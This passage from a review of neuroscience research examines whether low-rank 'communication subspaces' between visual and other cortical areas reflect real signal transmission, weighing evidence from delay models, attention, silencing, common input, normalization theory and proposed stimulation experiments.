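where x_m(t) contains the values of the latent variables, d_m contains the neurons' average rates, and each column of C_m is the activity pattern through which one latent variable appears in the area. A latent variable shared by V1 and V2 has the same time course in both, but with a delay in one of them. Apart from a tiny noise term, the covariance between its value in V1 at time t1 and its value in V2 at time t2 is

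exp(−(t2 − t1 − D)² / 2τ²)

Here τ sets how quickly the signal changes, and D is the delay. The covariance is largest when t2 = t1 + D, so a positive D means V1 leads and a negative D means V2 leads. The fitting procedure estimates D and τ for each latent variable from the recordings.

The delays help separate signals that travel in opposite directions. Suppose one signal p travels from V1 to V2 while an equally strong, unrelated signal q travels back. A method that ignores time can't distinguish p and q from the mixtures p + q and p − q, because these are also uncorrelated and equally strong. The model can, because it allows each latent variable only one peak in its covariance between the areas. If the delay is 15 milliseconds each way, p + q has two peaks, at +15 and −15 milliseconds. The separation is harder if the signals change slowly compared with the delay, because the two peaks then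 merge.

Gokcen and colleagues tested this on three simulated populations, with one signal passing from A to B to C and another from C to B to A, at 15 milliseconds per step. Their method estimated the delays as 14.7 to 15.0 milliseconds and recovered the two time courses almost perfectly. Group factor analysis, which ignores delays, gave two latent variables that each mixed both signals. This was an easy test, with 1,000 trials and little noise. In a more realistic simulation, with 100 trials and noise ten times as strong as the shared activity, the average error in the delays was only about 1 millisecond, although the time bins were 20 milliseconds long.

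The extended method found signals in both directions in the V1–V2 recordings, as well as some that remained within one area. *Flexibility of signaling across and within visual cortical areas V1 and V2* (Krishna, 2025) also used a latent-variable model to identify feedforward, feedback and within-area signals in simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in these areas.

Gokcen and colleagues then examined a session with recordings from three visual areas, V1, V2 and V3d. The receptive fields in V1 and V3d largely overlapped, but those in V2 lay elsewhere. All three areas shared one slow signal, with V3d leading V2 and V2 leading V1. V1 and V3d also shared faster signals that did not involve V2, with V1 leading. The two directions therefore used different patterns in the same recording, and the signals limited to V1 and V3d linked neurons that responded to the same part of the scene.

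A delay still doesn't prove that one area drives the other. V3d could pass the slow signal to V2, which passes it on to V1, or send it to both areas directly with different delays. An unrecorded area could also send it to all three. Delay estimates can also fail. When *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices* applied DLAG to mice making reaching movements, some delays did not differ significantly from zero and others did not settle within the allowed range of ±200 milliseconds. The analysis excluded both kinds, along with sessions that had too few trials.

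DLAG also assumes that each pattern and delay stays constant within a fit, so a single fit can't show whether the subspace rotates. One solution is to fit the model separately to different parts of a trial. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* uses the multi-area version of DLAG to compare standard runs of a licking sequence with runs in which the animal had to backtrack.

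### Attention without a change in rank

Researchers can compare neural activity when an animal attends to a stimulus and when it attends elsewhere, while keeping the stimulus the same. *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace* (Srinath, Ruff and Cohen, 2021) analysed recordings from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds strongly to visual motion, and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Two monkeys watched two drifting patterns and looked towards whichever one changed direction. One pattern was within the receptive fields of the recorded neurons, and the other was on the opposite side of the screen. A cue indicated where the change would probably occur. The monkeys detected about 77 per cent of changes at the cued location and 52 per cent at the other.

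The analysis covered 15 sessions, averaging 20 units in MT and 23 in the colliculus. A unit is a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons. Srinath and colleagues used only responses to identical patterns, before any change in direction. They split each population into two halves, used reduced-rank regression to predict activity in both areas from each source half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

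| Source and target | Dimensions with attention | Dimensions without attention | Effect of attention on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT to colliculus | 1.8 | 1.75 | Better |
| Colliculus to MT | 1.6 | 1.55 | Better |
| MT to other MT units | 3.67 | 3.74 | No significant change |
| Colliculus to other colliculus units | 4.0 | 3.9 | No significant change |

In awake animals, interactions between the cortex and the midbrain also needed fewer dimensions than interactions within each area. Attention improved the prediction of each area's activity from the other's without changing the number of dimensions. This improvement was unrelated to attention's effect on the average correlation between pairs of neurons.

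In a separate data set, V1 activity also predicted MT activity better when the monkeys attended to a location within the MT neuron's receptive field. Each recording included only one MT neuron, which limits the rank to 1, so the data can't show whether attention changes the dimensionality.

Despite the paper's title, the subspace may have changed even though its number of dimensions didn't. Srinath and colleagues also used weights fitted with attention to predict activity without it, and vice versa. The models within each area worked almost as well after this swap, but the models between areas lost accuracy. This result counts against the simplest version of Kohn's suggestion, in which more activity moves into a fixed linear subspace, because the old weights should then work just as well. It is compatible with either rotation or a change in gain, as the example at the start of this section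 shows.

Srinath and colleagues point out that a fixed nonlinear relation could also explain the loss. Attention might move activity to a steeper part of the target's response curve, which would improve transmission without changing the synapses.

Two simulated circuits make a change of this kind plausible. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, increasing the gain of feedback from V2 to V1 strengthens communication between the areas. In *Distributed and dynamical communication*, attention improves prediction at every rank, and three dimensions achieve 98.4 per cent of the full model's accuracy. The number of dimensions counted still rises from three to four, because the fourth adds just enough accuracy to pass the threshold. Attention also increases rhythmic synchrony in that circuit, so the subspace and coherence accounts may be compatible.

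### Influences that shift within a tenth of a second

Experiments on mice suggest that the patterns linking two areas can change much faster than attention usually does. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced one visual area and measured the effect on another. They recorded from V1 and the lateromedial area (LM), considered the mouse counterpart of V2. The mice had learned to lick for a reward when they saw one of two striped patterns, and not to lick when they saw the other.

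Each pattern appeared for half a second. On some trials, a pulse of light activated inhibitory neurons in one area for 150 milliseconds, which reduced the firing of the other neurons there by a median of more than 90 per cent. The pulse started at one of eight times, about 65 milliseconds apart. Javadzadeh and Hofer compared activity in the other area with activity in the same time window on trials without light.

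Silencing V1 reduced firing in LM by a median of 33 per cent, but silencing LM had no clear overall effect on V1 because some V1 neurons fired more and others less. Many neurons were affected in only some of the windows. Measuring average activity would have missed most of LM's influence.

Javadzadeh and Hofer defined the communication direction for each window as the direction in the target's activity space that best separated silenced trials from normal ones. They compared the directions from different windows using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. The similarity decayed as the time between windows increased, as the table shows. The time constant is how long an exponentially decaying quantity takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value.

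| Influence | Time constant, rewarded pattern | Time constant, unrewarded pattern |
|---|---|---|
| V1 on LM | 122 ms | 121 ms |
| LM on V1 | 15 ms | 121 ms |

The value of 15 milliseconds is only a rough estimate, because the windows started about 65 milliseconds apart. It indicates mainly that little similarity was left by the next window. The difference from the other conditions is still large, because an exponential with a time constant of 121 milliseconds retains 58 per cent of its value after 65 milliseconds. Neighbouring windows also overlapped by more than half, which should have made them more similar.

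The faster change for the rewarded pattern was present before the mice licked, so movement is unlikely to explain it. In untrained mice, LM's influence on V1 changed about as slowly as it did for the unrewarded pattern in trained mice. The direction of the influence changed while its overall size stayed roughly constant, which suggests rotation rather than a change in gain.

The rotation may have consequences for behaviour. Silencing LM made it harder to tell from V1 activity which pattern the mouse was seeing, but only early in the response. Since the size of LM's influence stayed the same, Javadzadeh and Hofer suggest that its direction was initially aligned with the V1 dimension that distinguishes the patterns, then rotated away.

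### Whether the attention and silencing results conflict

These apparently contradictory results could both hold in the same brain, because they concern different quantities. Srinath and colleagues counted the source dimensions that predict a target's trial-to-trial fluctuations. Javadzadeh and Hofer measured a single direction in the target, along which average activity changes when the source is silenced. A subspace can rotate without changing its number of dimensions.

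The time scales also differ. Srinath and colleagues counted spikes over 200 milliseconds and combined many presentations from each attention condition, so a map that changed within 100 milliseconds in the same way on every presentation would appear in their analysis as one average map. Their own models lost accuracy when swapped between conditions, so their data don't show that the subspace stays fixed.

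The silencing results, for their part, don't prove that the map changes. If a source with average activity x affects the target through a fixed low-rank map W = UVᵀ, silencing the source removes

xW = (xU)Vᵀ

from the target's activity. The direction of this effect depends on x as well as W. Suppose the source has two predictive dimensions, each of which drives a different target neuron, and a private dimension. Its activity along the three dimensions is (3, 1, 10) at one moment and (1, 3, 10) a little later. Silencing it lowers the two target neurons by (3, 1) at first and by (1, 3) later. The cosine similarity between these effects is only 0.6, although no weight has changed.

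Javadzadeh and Hofer checked whether changing activity could explain their result and found that the average activity of both areas changed direction much more slowly than the influence did. But this would also be true in the example, where the similarity between the two source states is 0.96 because the private activity is large and constant. They repeated the check with the 20 per cent of source neurons whose activity varied most over time. This would reveal a change concentrated in a few neurons, but perhaps not small changes across many. To exclude movement within a fixed subspace, one would need to identify the predictive dimensions in the source and track the activity along them.

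The silencing results are harder to reconcile with those of Semedo and colleagues, who found that V1–V2 dimensions were nearly the same in the middle and late parts of the response. The monkeys were anaesthetised, which could have made their activity more stable. Their lack of a task can't fully explain the difference, because LM's influence on V1 also shifted in untrained mice that were only watching. The correlations in the monkeys may also partly reflect slow fluctuations common to both areas, which would keep the fitted dimensions stable even if the direct influence of one area on the other was changing.

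### Gating by context through fixed connections

A change of context can alter what one area passes to another without altering the connections between them. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism for this, based on earlier recordings from rats. The rats heard sounds that combined a high or low warble with a noise from the left or right. In some blocks of trials, the pitch of the warble determined whether they should lick for a reward, and in others the location of the noise did.

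The primary auditory cortex (A1) represented both features in both contexts. A linear decoder trained on trials in which a feature was irrelevant also worked when the feature was relevant, so the two contexts share a sensory dimension. Decoders trained on trials in which the feature was relevant worked less well when it was irrelevant. Barbosa and colleagues concluded that a relevant sound that calls for a response also produces activity along another dimension, which they call the selection axis. The prefrontal cortex represented only the selected information.

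To find a possible mechanism, they trained an artificial network on a similar task and examined how the network solved it. The network needed at least three groups of neurons. Two of them, A and B, each passed on one feature, only in the context where that feature mattered. In the other context, additional input pushed the group's neurons towards the flat top of their response curve, where they fired more but responded less to the sound.

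In a simplified form, let a and b be the inputs from the two features, and let a target neuron add the firing of the two groups with fixed weights:

y = g_A a + g_B b

In the first context, g_A is 1 and g_B is 0.1, so the target mostly follows a. In the second context, the gains are reversed and it mostly follows b. A regression from the sound features to the target would show a rotated map. A regression from the firing rates r_A = g_A a and r_B = g_B b would give the same map in both contexts, y = r_A + r_B, but the activity passing through it would differ. A change in gain within the source can therefore look like a rotation or like activity moving into a fixed subspace, depending on whether the regression starts from the sound features or the firing rates.

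The network model implied that each of the two groups of neurons should fire less before the sound in the context where it passes on its feature. Further analysis of the rat recordings confirmed that A1 has a similar population structure. The evidence for communication between the areas is weaker, because the experiment recorded A1 and prefrontal neurons separately. Barbosa and colleagues simulated two connected areas and showed that prefrontal input could control the gains in A1 so that the relevant feature reached the prefrontal cortex through fixed connections. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible but doesn't show that rats use it.

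In *Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns*, Young, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context by recording from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex simultaneously in seven rats trained to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped track. They used reduced-rank regression to compare periods when a brain rhythm was strong with periods when it was weak, and canonical correlation analysis to follow the shared activity over time.

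Activity in the shared subspace was more closely related to the rats' behaviour than either region's local activity was. Running speed and brain rhythms, particularly the theta rhythm (6 to 12 Hz), affected both the structure of the subspace and how well it predicted activity. Theta is most prominent when a rat is moving and exploring, so its effect is hard to separate from that of behaviour. If both regions receive signals about the rat's movement, their shared activity would relate to behaviour even if neither region sent signals to the other.

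Young and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues that fits Kohn's suggestion better. In that experiment, activity within the subspace linking the prefrontal and motor cortex became stronger when slow waves in the motor cortex followed bursts of activity in the hippocampus.

### A third variable that gates the interaction

Running speed and arousal change continuously, so comparing a few separate conditions can miss much of their effect. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026), by Celotto and colleagues, adds such a variable directly to the regression. With a single modulating variable z and one gated pattern, the map from source to target becomes

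W(z) = W + z u vᵀ

Here W is the average map, u is a source pattern, and v is a target pattern. When z is zero, only the average map applies. As z rises or falls, the link between u and v strengthens or reverses. Celotto and colleagues call each combination of modulator, source pattern and target pattern a multiplicative interaction channel.

Without the extra term, a regression can miss an interaction completely. In one of their simulations, a target neuron depended on two source neurons roughly as

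y = x1 + z x2

where z averaged zero. When z is 1, a rise in x2 raises y, and when z is −1, the same rise lowers it. The effects cancel, as in the earlier example of a squared response, so an ordinary regression gives x2 no weight however strong the gating is.

The fitting procedure first removes the source and target activity that the modulator alone predicts, because running, for example, can raise activity in both areas and make them appear linked. It then fits the average map with reduced-rank regression, and finally fits the gated patterns to the activity that remains. In simulations, skipping the first step inflated the rank of the average map when the modulator drove both populations.

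One alternative is to sort the data by the modulator and fit a separate map to each group, but Celotto and colleagues found that this explained less of the variance in simulations. Using only a few groups blurs the changes in the map, while using many leaves too little data for each fit.

They applied their method to new recordings from the visual cortex of head-fixed mice watching gratings or natural movies. The source was axons that reach V1 from the anterior cingulate area, part of the prefrontal cortex, and the targets were inhibitory V1 neurons known as VIP cells. Pupil size and running speed, two measures of the animal's state, served as the modulator.

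The animal's state significantly changed the interaction in 13 of 28 sessions. To see how, Celotto and colleagues tested whether each gated pattern lay inside the average communication subspace. The variance that gating explained fell significantly when they forced the prefrontal patterns to stay within the source side of that subspace, but not when they forced the VIP patterns to stay within the target side. The animal's state therefore changed which prefrontal patterns were linked to the VIP cells, while the VIP patterns stayed much the same.

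This is evidence for rotation, but only on the source side. Some of the gating took place within the average subspace, where it could include changes in gain. The effect accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the VIP cells' total variance in the sessions where it was significant. The method lets the map change only in proportion to pupil size and running speed, so it would miss part of any nonlinear dependence on the animal's state. The analysis also used no delay, so it can't show whether the prefrontal cortex was driving the VIP cells.

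## Whether low-rank prediction shows communication

Most of the results so far come from regressions and correlations, which measure how the activity of two areas varies together. The claim that cortical areas communicate through a few dimensions goes further than that. It follows only if all four of these statements are true:

1. A few source dimensions are enough to predict the target's trial-to-trial fluctuations.
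2. The prediction works because the source sends signals to the target.
3. The fluctuations take the same route as the signals that a stimulus evokes.
4. What holds for tens of recorded neurons and one stimulus at a time also holds for whole areas in natural conditions.

Some researchers use "communication" in a weaker sense. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* defines it as the ability to predict activity in one area linearly from activity in another. Under that definition, showing that a low-rank prediction works is nearly enough to show low-dimensional communication, but it doesn't show how signals get from one area to the other.

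### Few dimensions are enough for the prediction

The evidence for this statement is good, although the absolute dimension counts are unreliable. The one-standard-error rule and short recordings both lower the count, and a ridge penalty alone can raise it. "Enough" means enough to match an unrestricted linear model, which left about 85 per cent of V2's variability unexplained in Semedo's recordings.

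Simulations in *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* tested the rule with ten source neurons, ten target neurons and true ranks from 0 to 5. The rule found the correct rank in most runs, but tended to underestimate it slightly when the true rank was 5. These runs included an extra test against shuffled data. In related simulations without that test, the rule indicated a link in 18 per cent of the cases where none existed, so an estimated rank of one is weak evidence of a link by itself.

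The best reply to these doubts is Semedo's comparison with held-out V1 neurons. The same rule for choosing the number of dimensions gave a higher number for these neurons than for V2, so a general bias towards low counts can't explain the difference.

The two targets might still have the same number of predictive dimensions and differ only in how concentrated the predictable variance is. Suppose each has four predictive dimensions and 15 units of predictable variance, divided as 9, 4, 1 and 1 for one target and 4, 4, 4 and 3 for the other. A rule that ignores dimensions contributing less than 2 units would count two dimensions for the first target and four for the second. The safest reading of the V1–V2 result is that most of the variance V1 activity predicts in V2 lies in fewer dimensions than most of the variance it predicts within V1.

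### Common input, arousal and signals in the other direction

The most serious objection concerns the step from prediction to transmission. For activity with its mean subtracted, the least-squares weights can also be written in terms of covariances:

W_LS = Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XY

where Σ_XX contains the covariances among the source neurons and Σ_XY the covariances between source and target neurons. Anything that makes the two areas vary together contributes to Σ_XY, whatever route it takes.

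Suppose a hidden signal z reaches both populations, and no source neuron connects to any target neuron:

x1 = z + e1, x2 = z + e2, x3 = e3

y1 = z + n1, y2 = 2z + n2

The signal and the noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. Least squares predicts y1 as (x1 + x2)/3 and y2 as 2(x1 + x2)/3. The weight matrix has rank 1, the predictive dimension is (1, 1, 0) and the target pattern is (1, 2). The three-neuron circuit near the start had the same subspace and target pattern, but there x1 and x2 drove the targets. Here the regression explains 33 per cent of the variance in y1 and 53 per cent in y2, although nothing passes between the areas.

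Common input also tends to produce a low-rank map. If k independent hidden signals are the only link between two areas, Σ_XY and W_LS each have rank at most k. Several signals reach many brain areas at once, such as those that accompany arousal and running, and a handful of them would give a low-rank map between two areas of any size.

Wu and Pillow consider the term "communication subspace" misleading because it implies that the method measures signals passing between regions. They point out that the same estimate could come from input shared with a third region, or from signals travelling from the supposed target to the supposed source. Celotto and colleagues prefer "additive interaction subspace" for similar reasons, and add that swapping source and target doesn't establish which way signals travel either.

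A reviewer of *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* noted that noise correlations can reflect direct connections, indirect connections or shared inputs. Xue, Morton and colleagues found that layers within macaque V1 also interact through a low-dimensional subspace, which changes with the stimulus and with wakefulness. They say it is unknown whether such coordinated activity has directed or shared origins.

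One reply relies on the mismatch between predictive and dominant dimensions. A brain-wide fluctuation should be prominent in V1 and so lie along its dominant dimensions, but Semedo found that V2 follows other patterns. A single global fluctuation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though a weaker or more specific common input remains possible. The example shows this if we add a local fluctuation u, with a variance of 4, that raises x1 and lowers x2 by the same amount. The source then varies three times as much along (1, −1, 0) as along (1, 1, 0), so its dominant dimension is private, but the regression weights don't change. Common input can thus reproduce both of Semedo's main findings, the low rank and the mismatch.

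Timing is better evidence of communication than low-rank prediction. Early on, V1 leads V2 by 2 to 3 milliseconds. A third area could produce this lead only if its input reached V1 that much sooner than V2, which is possible but requires a coincidence. This argument applies only to the brief early period, because later correlations are broad and V2 often leads.

Researchers can also measure a suspected common cause and subtract its effects, as Celotto and colleagues do with pupil size and running speed. But this removes only what the measurement captures, so the effects of unmeasured inputs remain in full. If a measure of the common cause z contains as much noise as signal, regressing the measure out of both areas leaves half of the covariance that z caused.

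The normalization theory models V1 and V2 as two connected circuits. In this model, strengthening the feedback from V2 to V1 improves the prediction of V2 from V1 and worsens the prediction of V1 from other V1 neurons. An experimenter who saw only the recordings might conclude that V1 was sending more to V2, although the change was in the feedback.

### Neurons known to project to the target

If the predictions depend on direct connections, the neurons that make those connections should predict the target better than their neighbours do. *Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability* (Oude Lohuis et al., 2026), a conference abstract, reports a test of this in mice. The team imaged neural activity in V1 and two higher visual areas, the posteromedial area (PM) and the anterolateral area. They used a virus that travels back along axons to label the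 V1 cells that project to PM and the PM cells that project to V1.

The labelled neurons accounted for more of the activity in their target area than unlabelled neurons did, in both directions. But most of the variability the areas shared was related to the animal's behaviour. When the researchers removed this component, predictions between areas worsened overall and the advantage of the labelled neurons became clearer.

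An invented example shows how both could happen. If behaviour lets either group explain 10 per cent of the target's variance, and the direct connection adds 2 per cent for labelled cells and 1 per cent for unlabelled ones, the totals are 12 and 11 per cent. Removing behaviour's contribution leaves 2 and 1 per cent. Most of the prediction disappears, but the labelled cells now explain twice as much variance as the unlabelled ones, where before they explained less than a tenth more.

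This is the most direct evidence so far that communication subspaces reflect a mixture of common input, in the broad sense, and activity that depends on which cells project where. In awake mice, common input makes up the larger part of what the method finds. The proportions may differ in Semedo's monkeys, which couldn't run or look around because they were anaesthetised, although anaesthesia also produces widespread fluctuations.

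The patterns that V1 and PM shared also appeared in unlabelled cells, though more weakly. This would be expected if projecting neurons take part in activity that extends through the local population, and it fits Semedo's simulation, in which unconnected neurons helped to predict the target. Some unlabelled cells may also project to PM, because viruses rarely reach every projecting neuron, and this would make the measured advantage of labelled cells too small.

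V1 cells that project to PM predict its activity better than their neighbours do, but this doesn't show which way the signal travels. The projecting cells were most strongly correlated with the PM cells that project back to V1, which suggests loops. If they also receive input from PM, as their counterparts in monkeys do from V2, they would have this advantage even if most of the shared signal travelled from PM to V1.

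### What silencing the source adds

An intervention can settle whether one area influences another at all, without relying on statistical association. When Javadzadeh and Hofer silenced V1 in mice, activity in the higher area LM fell compared with trials without silencing, and silencing LM also changed activity in V1. Common input can't explain this result, because a third area that drives both V1 and LM would keep driving LM while V1 was silent.

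Silencing the source area can't show which dimensions of its activity affect the target, because it removes all of the source's activity patterns at once. It measures only the effect of the product xW, where x is the source activity and W is the map to the target.

Repeating the silencing experiment in different source states could in principle reveal the rank of the map. If the map W is linear and fixed, every effect xW is a combination of the same r target patterns, where r is the rank of W. If silencing at eight moments changes the target along three independent directions, the rank must be at least 3, unless the map changed between those moments. Javadzadeh and Hofer found that the affected subpopulations of target neurons changed within a tenth of a second. A single fixed dimension can't account for this, but a fixed map with several dimensions might.

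Silencing is limited evidence about normal signalling for two other reasons. A 150-millisecond pulse is long enough for effects to pass through other areas, so part of LM's response may be indirect. Silencing also changes activity far more than a natural fluctuation does. It removes most of the source's output and shifts the target neurons to a different part of their response curves, where they may respond differently to any remaining input.

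### Whether fluctuations and stimulus signals take the same route

Semedo analysed fluctuations around the average response, but V1 also has to send V2 information about the stimulus, which may use different dimensions. Suppose V1 strongly affects V2 along two dimensions. V1's activity fluctuates along only one of them while a given grating is on the screen, and its average activity shifts along the other when the grating changes. A regression on the fluctuations would find a rank of 1 and classify the dimension that carries stimulus information as private to V1.

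Subtracting the average response creates this blind spot, but a regression that keeps the average response also picks up every similarity caused by both areas responding to the same image.

The best evidence that low-rank prediction shows communication is Semedo's finding that a V1 subspace fitted to trial-to-trial fluctuations predicts V2's full responses to gratings nearly as well as one fitted to those responses. This is stronger evidence about which dimensions of V1 activity are related to V2 than about whether the signals reach V2 through V1. Activity in both areas would change from one grating to the next even if stimulus information reached V2 by another path, and the regression can't distinguish that case from transmission through V1.

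Wu and Pillow suggest comparing the communication subspace with the dimensions that encode the stimulus or the task. They cite recent studies in which the main communication dimensions often aligned with task-relevant variables, depending on the context. Alignment would explain how fluctuations and signals share a route, but a target area can't filter out noise that travels along the same dimension as the signal. Weiss and Coen-Cagli note that when they developed their measure, the effect of shared variability on the transmission of sensory information between areas was unknown. Applying such a measure to recordings would show how much of the stimulus information in V1 lies in the fitted subspace, but not whether V2 gets that information from V1.

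### From one grating and tens of neurons to whole areas

Wu and Pillow point out that the rank can be low for each stimulus and still be high across all of them. Semedo fitted the responses to each of eight gratings separately and found about two dimensions for each. The table shows how many dimensions eight such stimuli could use in total.

| How the eight pairs of dimensions overlap | Dimensions for each stimulus | Dimensions for all eight |
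|---|---|---|
| Every stimulus uses the same two | 2 | 2 |
| Each grating shares one dimension with the next, and the eighth with the first | 2 | 8 |
| All share one dimension, and each has another of its own | 2 | 9 |
| No two stimuli share a dimension | 2 | 16 |

The case in the last row does not require the connections to change. If one fixed map passes on 16 source dimensions, and each grating makes the source vary along a different two of them, a separate regression for each grating gives a rank of 2. A regression on the pooled data could give a rank of 16 if the recording includes at least 16 target neurons. A visual system that handles thousands of different scenes could use only a few dimensions at a time but far more in total.

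When Semedo pooled the eight gratings, the average number of dimensions for V2 rose from 2.2 to 5.2, so the dimensions for different gratings overlap only partly. The pooled count may also be too low. A dimension that explains 8 per cent of the target's variance during one grating and nothing during the others explains only about 1 per cent of the pooled variance, and the selection rule would often drop it. The comparison with held-out V1 neurons still holds after pooling.

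Gratings are also unusually simple images. In the normalization theory, inputs that spread over many neurons, such as noise or natural images, lead to more communication dimensions than localised inputs such as gratings. So the number found with gratings is a poor estimate of the number in everyday vision, even if V2 always needs fewer dimensions than V1.

The small samples can also miss patterns that are faint in each neuron but strong across the population. Suppose each V1 neuron carries a weak shared pattern with a variance of 0.01, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The best weighted sum of 100 neurons recovers 50 per cent of the pattern's variance, and the best sum of 10,000 recovers 99 per cent. A recording of a hundred neurons will therefore miss some patterns that a target area with thousands of inputs could use.

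The location of the sampled neurons also matters. In simulated networks, Gozel and Doiron's *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* samples 50 neurons from discs of different sizes. With larger discs, activity within an area had higher dimensionality and prediction between areas was worse. Gozel and Doiron conclude that a network's dynamics have no single dimensionality. An electrode array that covers a few millimetres of V1 and a bundle of electrodes in V2 sample the two areas differently, even with equal numbers of neurons.

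Larger recordings can address much of this, and capping the rank makes them practical. In Celotto and colleagues' simulations, the data needed for a reduced-rank fit grew in proportion to the number of neurons, while the data needed for an unrestricted fit grew with the square of that number. If the number of V2 dimensions levelled off well below the number for V1 as recordings grew, the extrapolation to whole areas would be much safer.

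### How local activity changes the measured subspace

Gozel and Doiron used their simulations to test what the regression measures when the true connections are known. An input layer of independent, randomly firing neurons drives a sender network, which drives a receiver network. Each network contains excitatory and inhibitory neurons on a square grid, and nearby neurons are more likely to connect. The receiver sends nothing back, and the two networks have no common input apart from what passes through the sender, so any relation between their activity must come from transmission.

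In the standard version, inhibition balances excitation and neurons fire irregularly with little correlation. Gozel and Doiron upset this balance by tripling either the spatial reach of the inhibitory connections or the time that inhibition takes to decay, from 8 to 24 milliseconds. Each change produced large patterns of activity. Neither changed the connections from sender to receiver, and slowing the inhibition changed no connections at all.

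| Where the patterns arise | Prediction of the receiver | Selected rank | Average correlation between the networks, wide inhibition | Average correlation between the networks, slow inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Better | Higher | 0.085 | 0.030 |
| Receiver | Worse | Lower | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Patterns that arise in the sender travel to the receiver, so the two networks fluctuate together, but patterns that arise in the receiver have no counterpart in the sender. Across all versions, prediction was best when the two networks' activity had similar dimensionality, and worst when the sender's dimensionality was much higher. Even when the dimensionality matched, prediction was disrupted if the two networks had different kinds of pattern.

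The two kinds of imbalance in the receiver reduce prediction accuracy for different reasons. To test whether the receiver responds linearly, Gozel and Doiron drove one half of the grid at 7 spikes per second and the other half at 3, then reversed the halves. In a linear network, the two responses would add up to the response to a uniform 10 spikes per second. With wide inhibition, the sum differed from the actual response by an average of 5.3 spikes per second per neuron, compared with 1.1 with slow inhibition. Wide inhibition therefore makes the relation nonlinear, so a weighted sum can't describe it even though the sender still drives the receiver.

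They then replayed identical spikes from the sender and changed only the starting voltages of the receiver's excitatory neurons. With slow inhibition, the large-scale activity of the receiver soon differed between the two runs. In this case the network is chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and its self-generated activity acts as noise in the regression. With wide inhibition, individual spikes differed but the overall patterns were the same.

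Given these results, a fall in rank or accuracy from one condition to another need not mean that an area sends less, since a change in the target's own activity can have the same effect. A low rank also does not require a narrow set of connections. Gozel and Doiron did not build a low-rank pathway into their network, yet the selected rank was far below the maximum of 50 in every version. This result qualifies the conclusion from Semedo's simulations, in which only weights made from a few basic patterns gave a low count. His model had neither spatial structure nor activity generated within the target.

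Prediction accuracy counts against strong local activity in V2 as the whole explanation for why V2 needed fewer dimensions than V1. In the simulations, the receiving area's own activity patterns lowered both the rank and the accuracy of the predictions, but V1 predicted V2 at least as accurately as it predicted held-out V1 neurons. Weaker local activity in V2 could still contribute.

The circuit in *Distributed and dynamical communication* also shows how subspaces can form and change while the wiring stays fixed. Patches of activity wander across its two areas. When a patch in each area reaches corresponding positions, the feedforward and feedback connections briefly synchronise them, until one jumps elsewhere. The sampled neurons therefore interact strongly at some moments and weakly at others. Cutting the feedforward connection lowered the higher area's ratio of spike-count variance to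 mean from 1.76 to 1.56. Most of the variability remained, so a target area can depend on a real connection and still generate most of its fluctuations itself.

### A low rank from normalization

Pal and colleagues' normalization theory derives a low-dimensional interaction from divisive normalization, a computation found in many parts of the brain. In this computation, the combined activity of a neuron's neighbours scales down the neuron's response to its own input. The theory implements normalization in models of V1 and V2, with connections within each area and in both directions between them.

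The derivation treats the circuit as linear for small fluctuations around its steady response to a stimulus. Noise in the circuit then determines how strongly every pair of neurons varies together at each frequency. Summing this shared variation over all frequencies gives the covariances, which are enough to calculate the reduced-rank regression without simulated recordings. The regression weights have the same rank as Σ_XY, the covariance between the areas, because multiplying by the invertible matrix Σ_XX⁻¹ doesn't change the rank. Explaining a low-dimensional subspace therefore means explaining why few patterns contribute to this covariance.

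According to the theory, normalization partly explains this low dimensionality. A grating drives some neurons strongly, and these suppress neighbours that it drives weakly. The suppressed neurons contribute little to the covariance between V1 and V2. In the model, with 30 source and 30 target neurons, predicting V2 took far fewer than 30 dimensions, and fewer than predicting other V1 neurons. Pal and colleagues did not adjust the parameters to obtain this result.

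The number of dimensions was fairly low even without normalization, and it rose when every V1 neuron connected to every V2 neuron. Even in a circuit with known equations, the number depends jointly on the connections, the stimulus, how many neurons the model contains and how many of them the analysis samples.

In this account, a communication subspace appears because normalization leaves few strongly active patterns for the areas to share, so the subspace needs no mechanism dedicated to routing. The theory predicts that weakening the inhibitory neurons thought to carry out normalization would raise the number of dimensions, which an experiment could test.

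The model matches the V1–V2 recordings only qualitatively. It simplifies the circuit by assuming that feedback arrives without delay and that the feedback weights exactly mirror the feedforward weights. When Pal and colleagues fitted the model's time constants to measured brain rhythms, they got values of 0.2 to 3 milliseconds, which are too short for individual neurons. The theory shows that normalization is sufficient to lower the dimensionality in such a circuit, but whether it does so in the cortex is still unknown.

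### Stimulating inside and outside the subspace

The most decisive experiment would evoke chosen activity patterns in the source area and measure the target's response. Researchers would first fit the subspace to ordinary activity. They would then evoke one pattern inside the subspace and one in the private dimensions, which don't predict the target's activity, using the same number of neurons and added spikes for each. If the subspace describes transmission, only the pattern inside it should change the target's activity.

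Current methods mostly add spikes, so a pattern such as (1, −1) is hard to produce directly. A source with both positive and negative weights gets around this. Suppose the regression finds that a target neuron follows

y = x1 + x2 − x3 − x4

where the negative weights could reflect inhibitory cells in between. The table gives the change in y that three hypotheses predict when each stimulated neuron fires one extra spike.

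| Neurons stimulated | The fitted weights describe transmission | The areas share only common input | The target follows total source activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 alone | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 alone | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Stimulating neurons 1 and 3 together is the crucial condition. Each neuron affects the target when stimulated alone, so if stimulating both has no effect, the cause must be the combination rather than a lack of connections. Comparing projecting neurons with non-projecting ones could not show that the combination matters.

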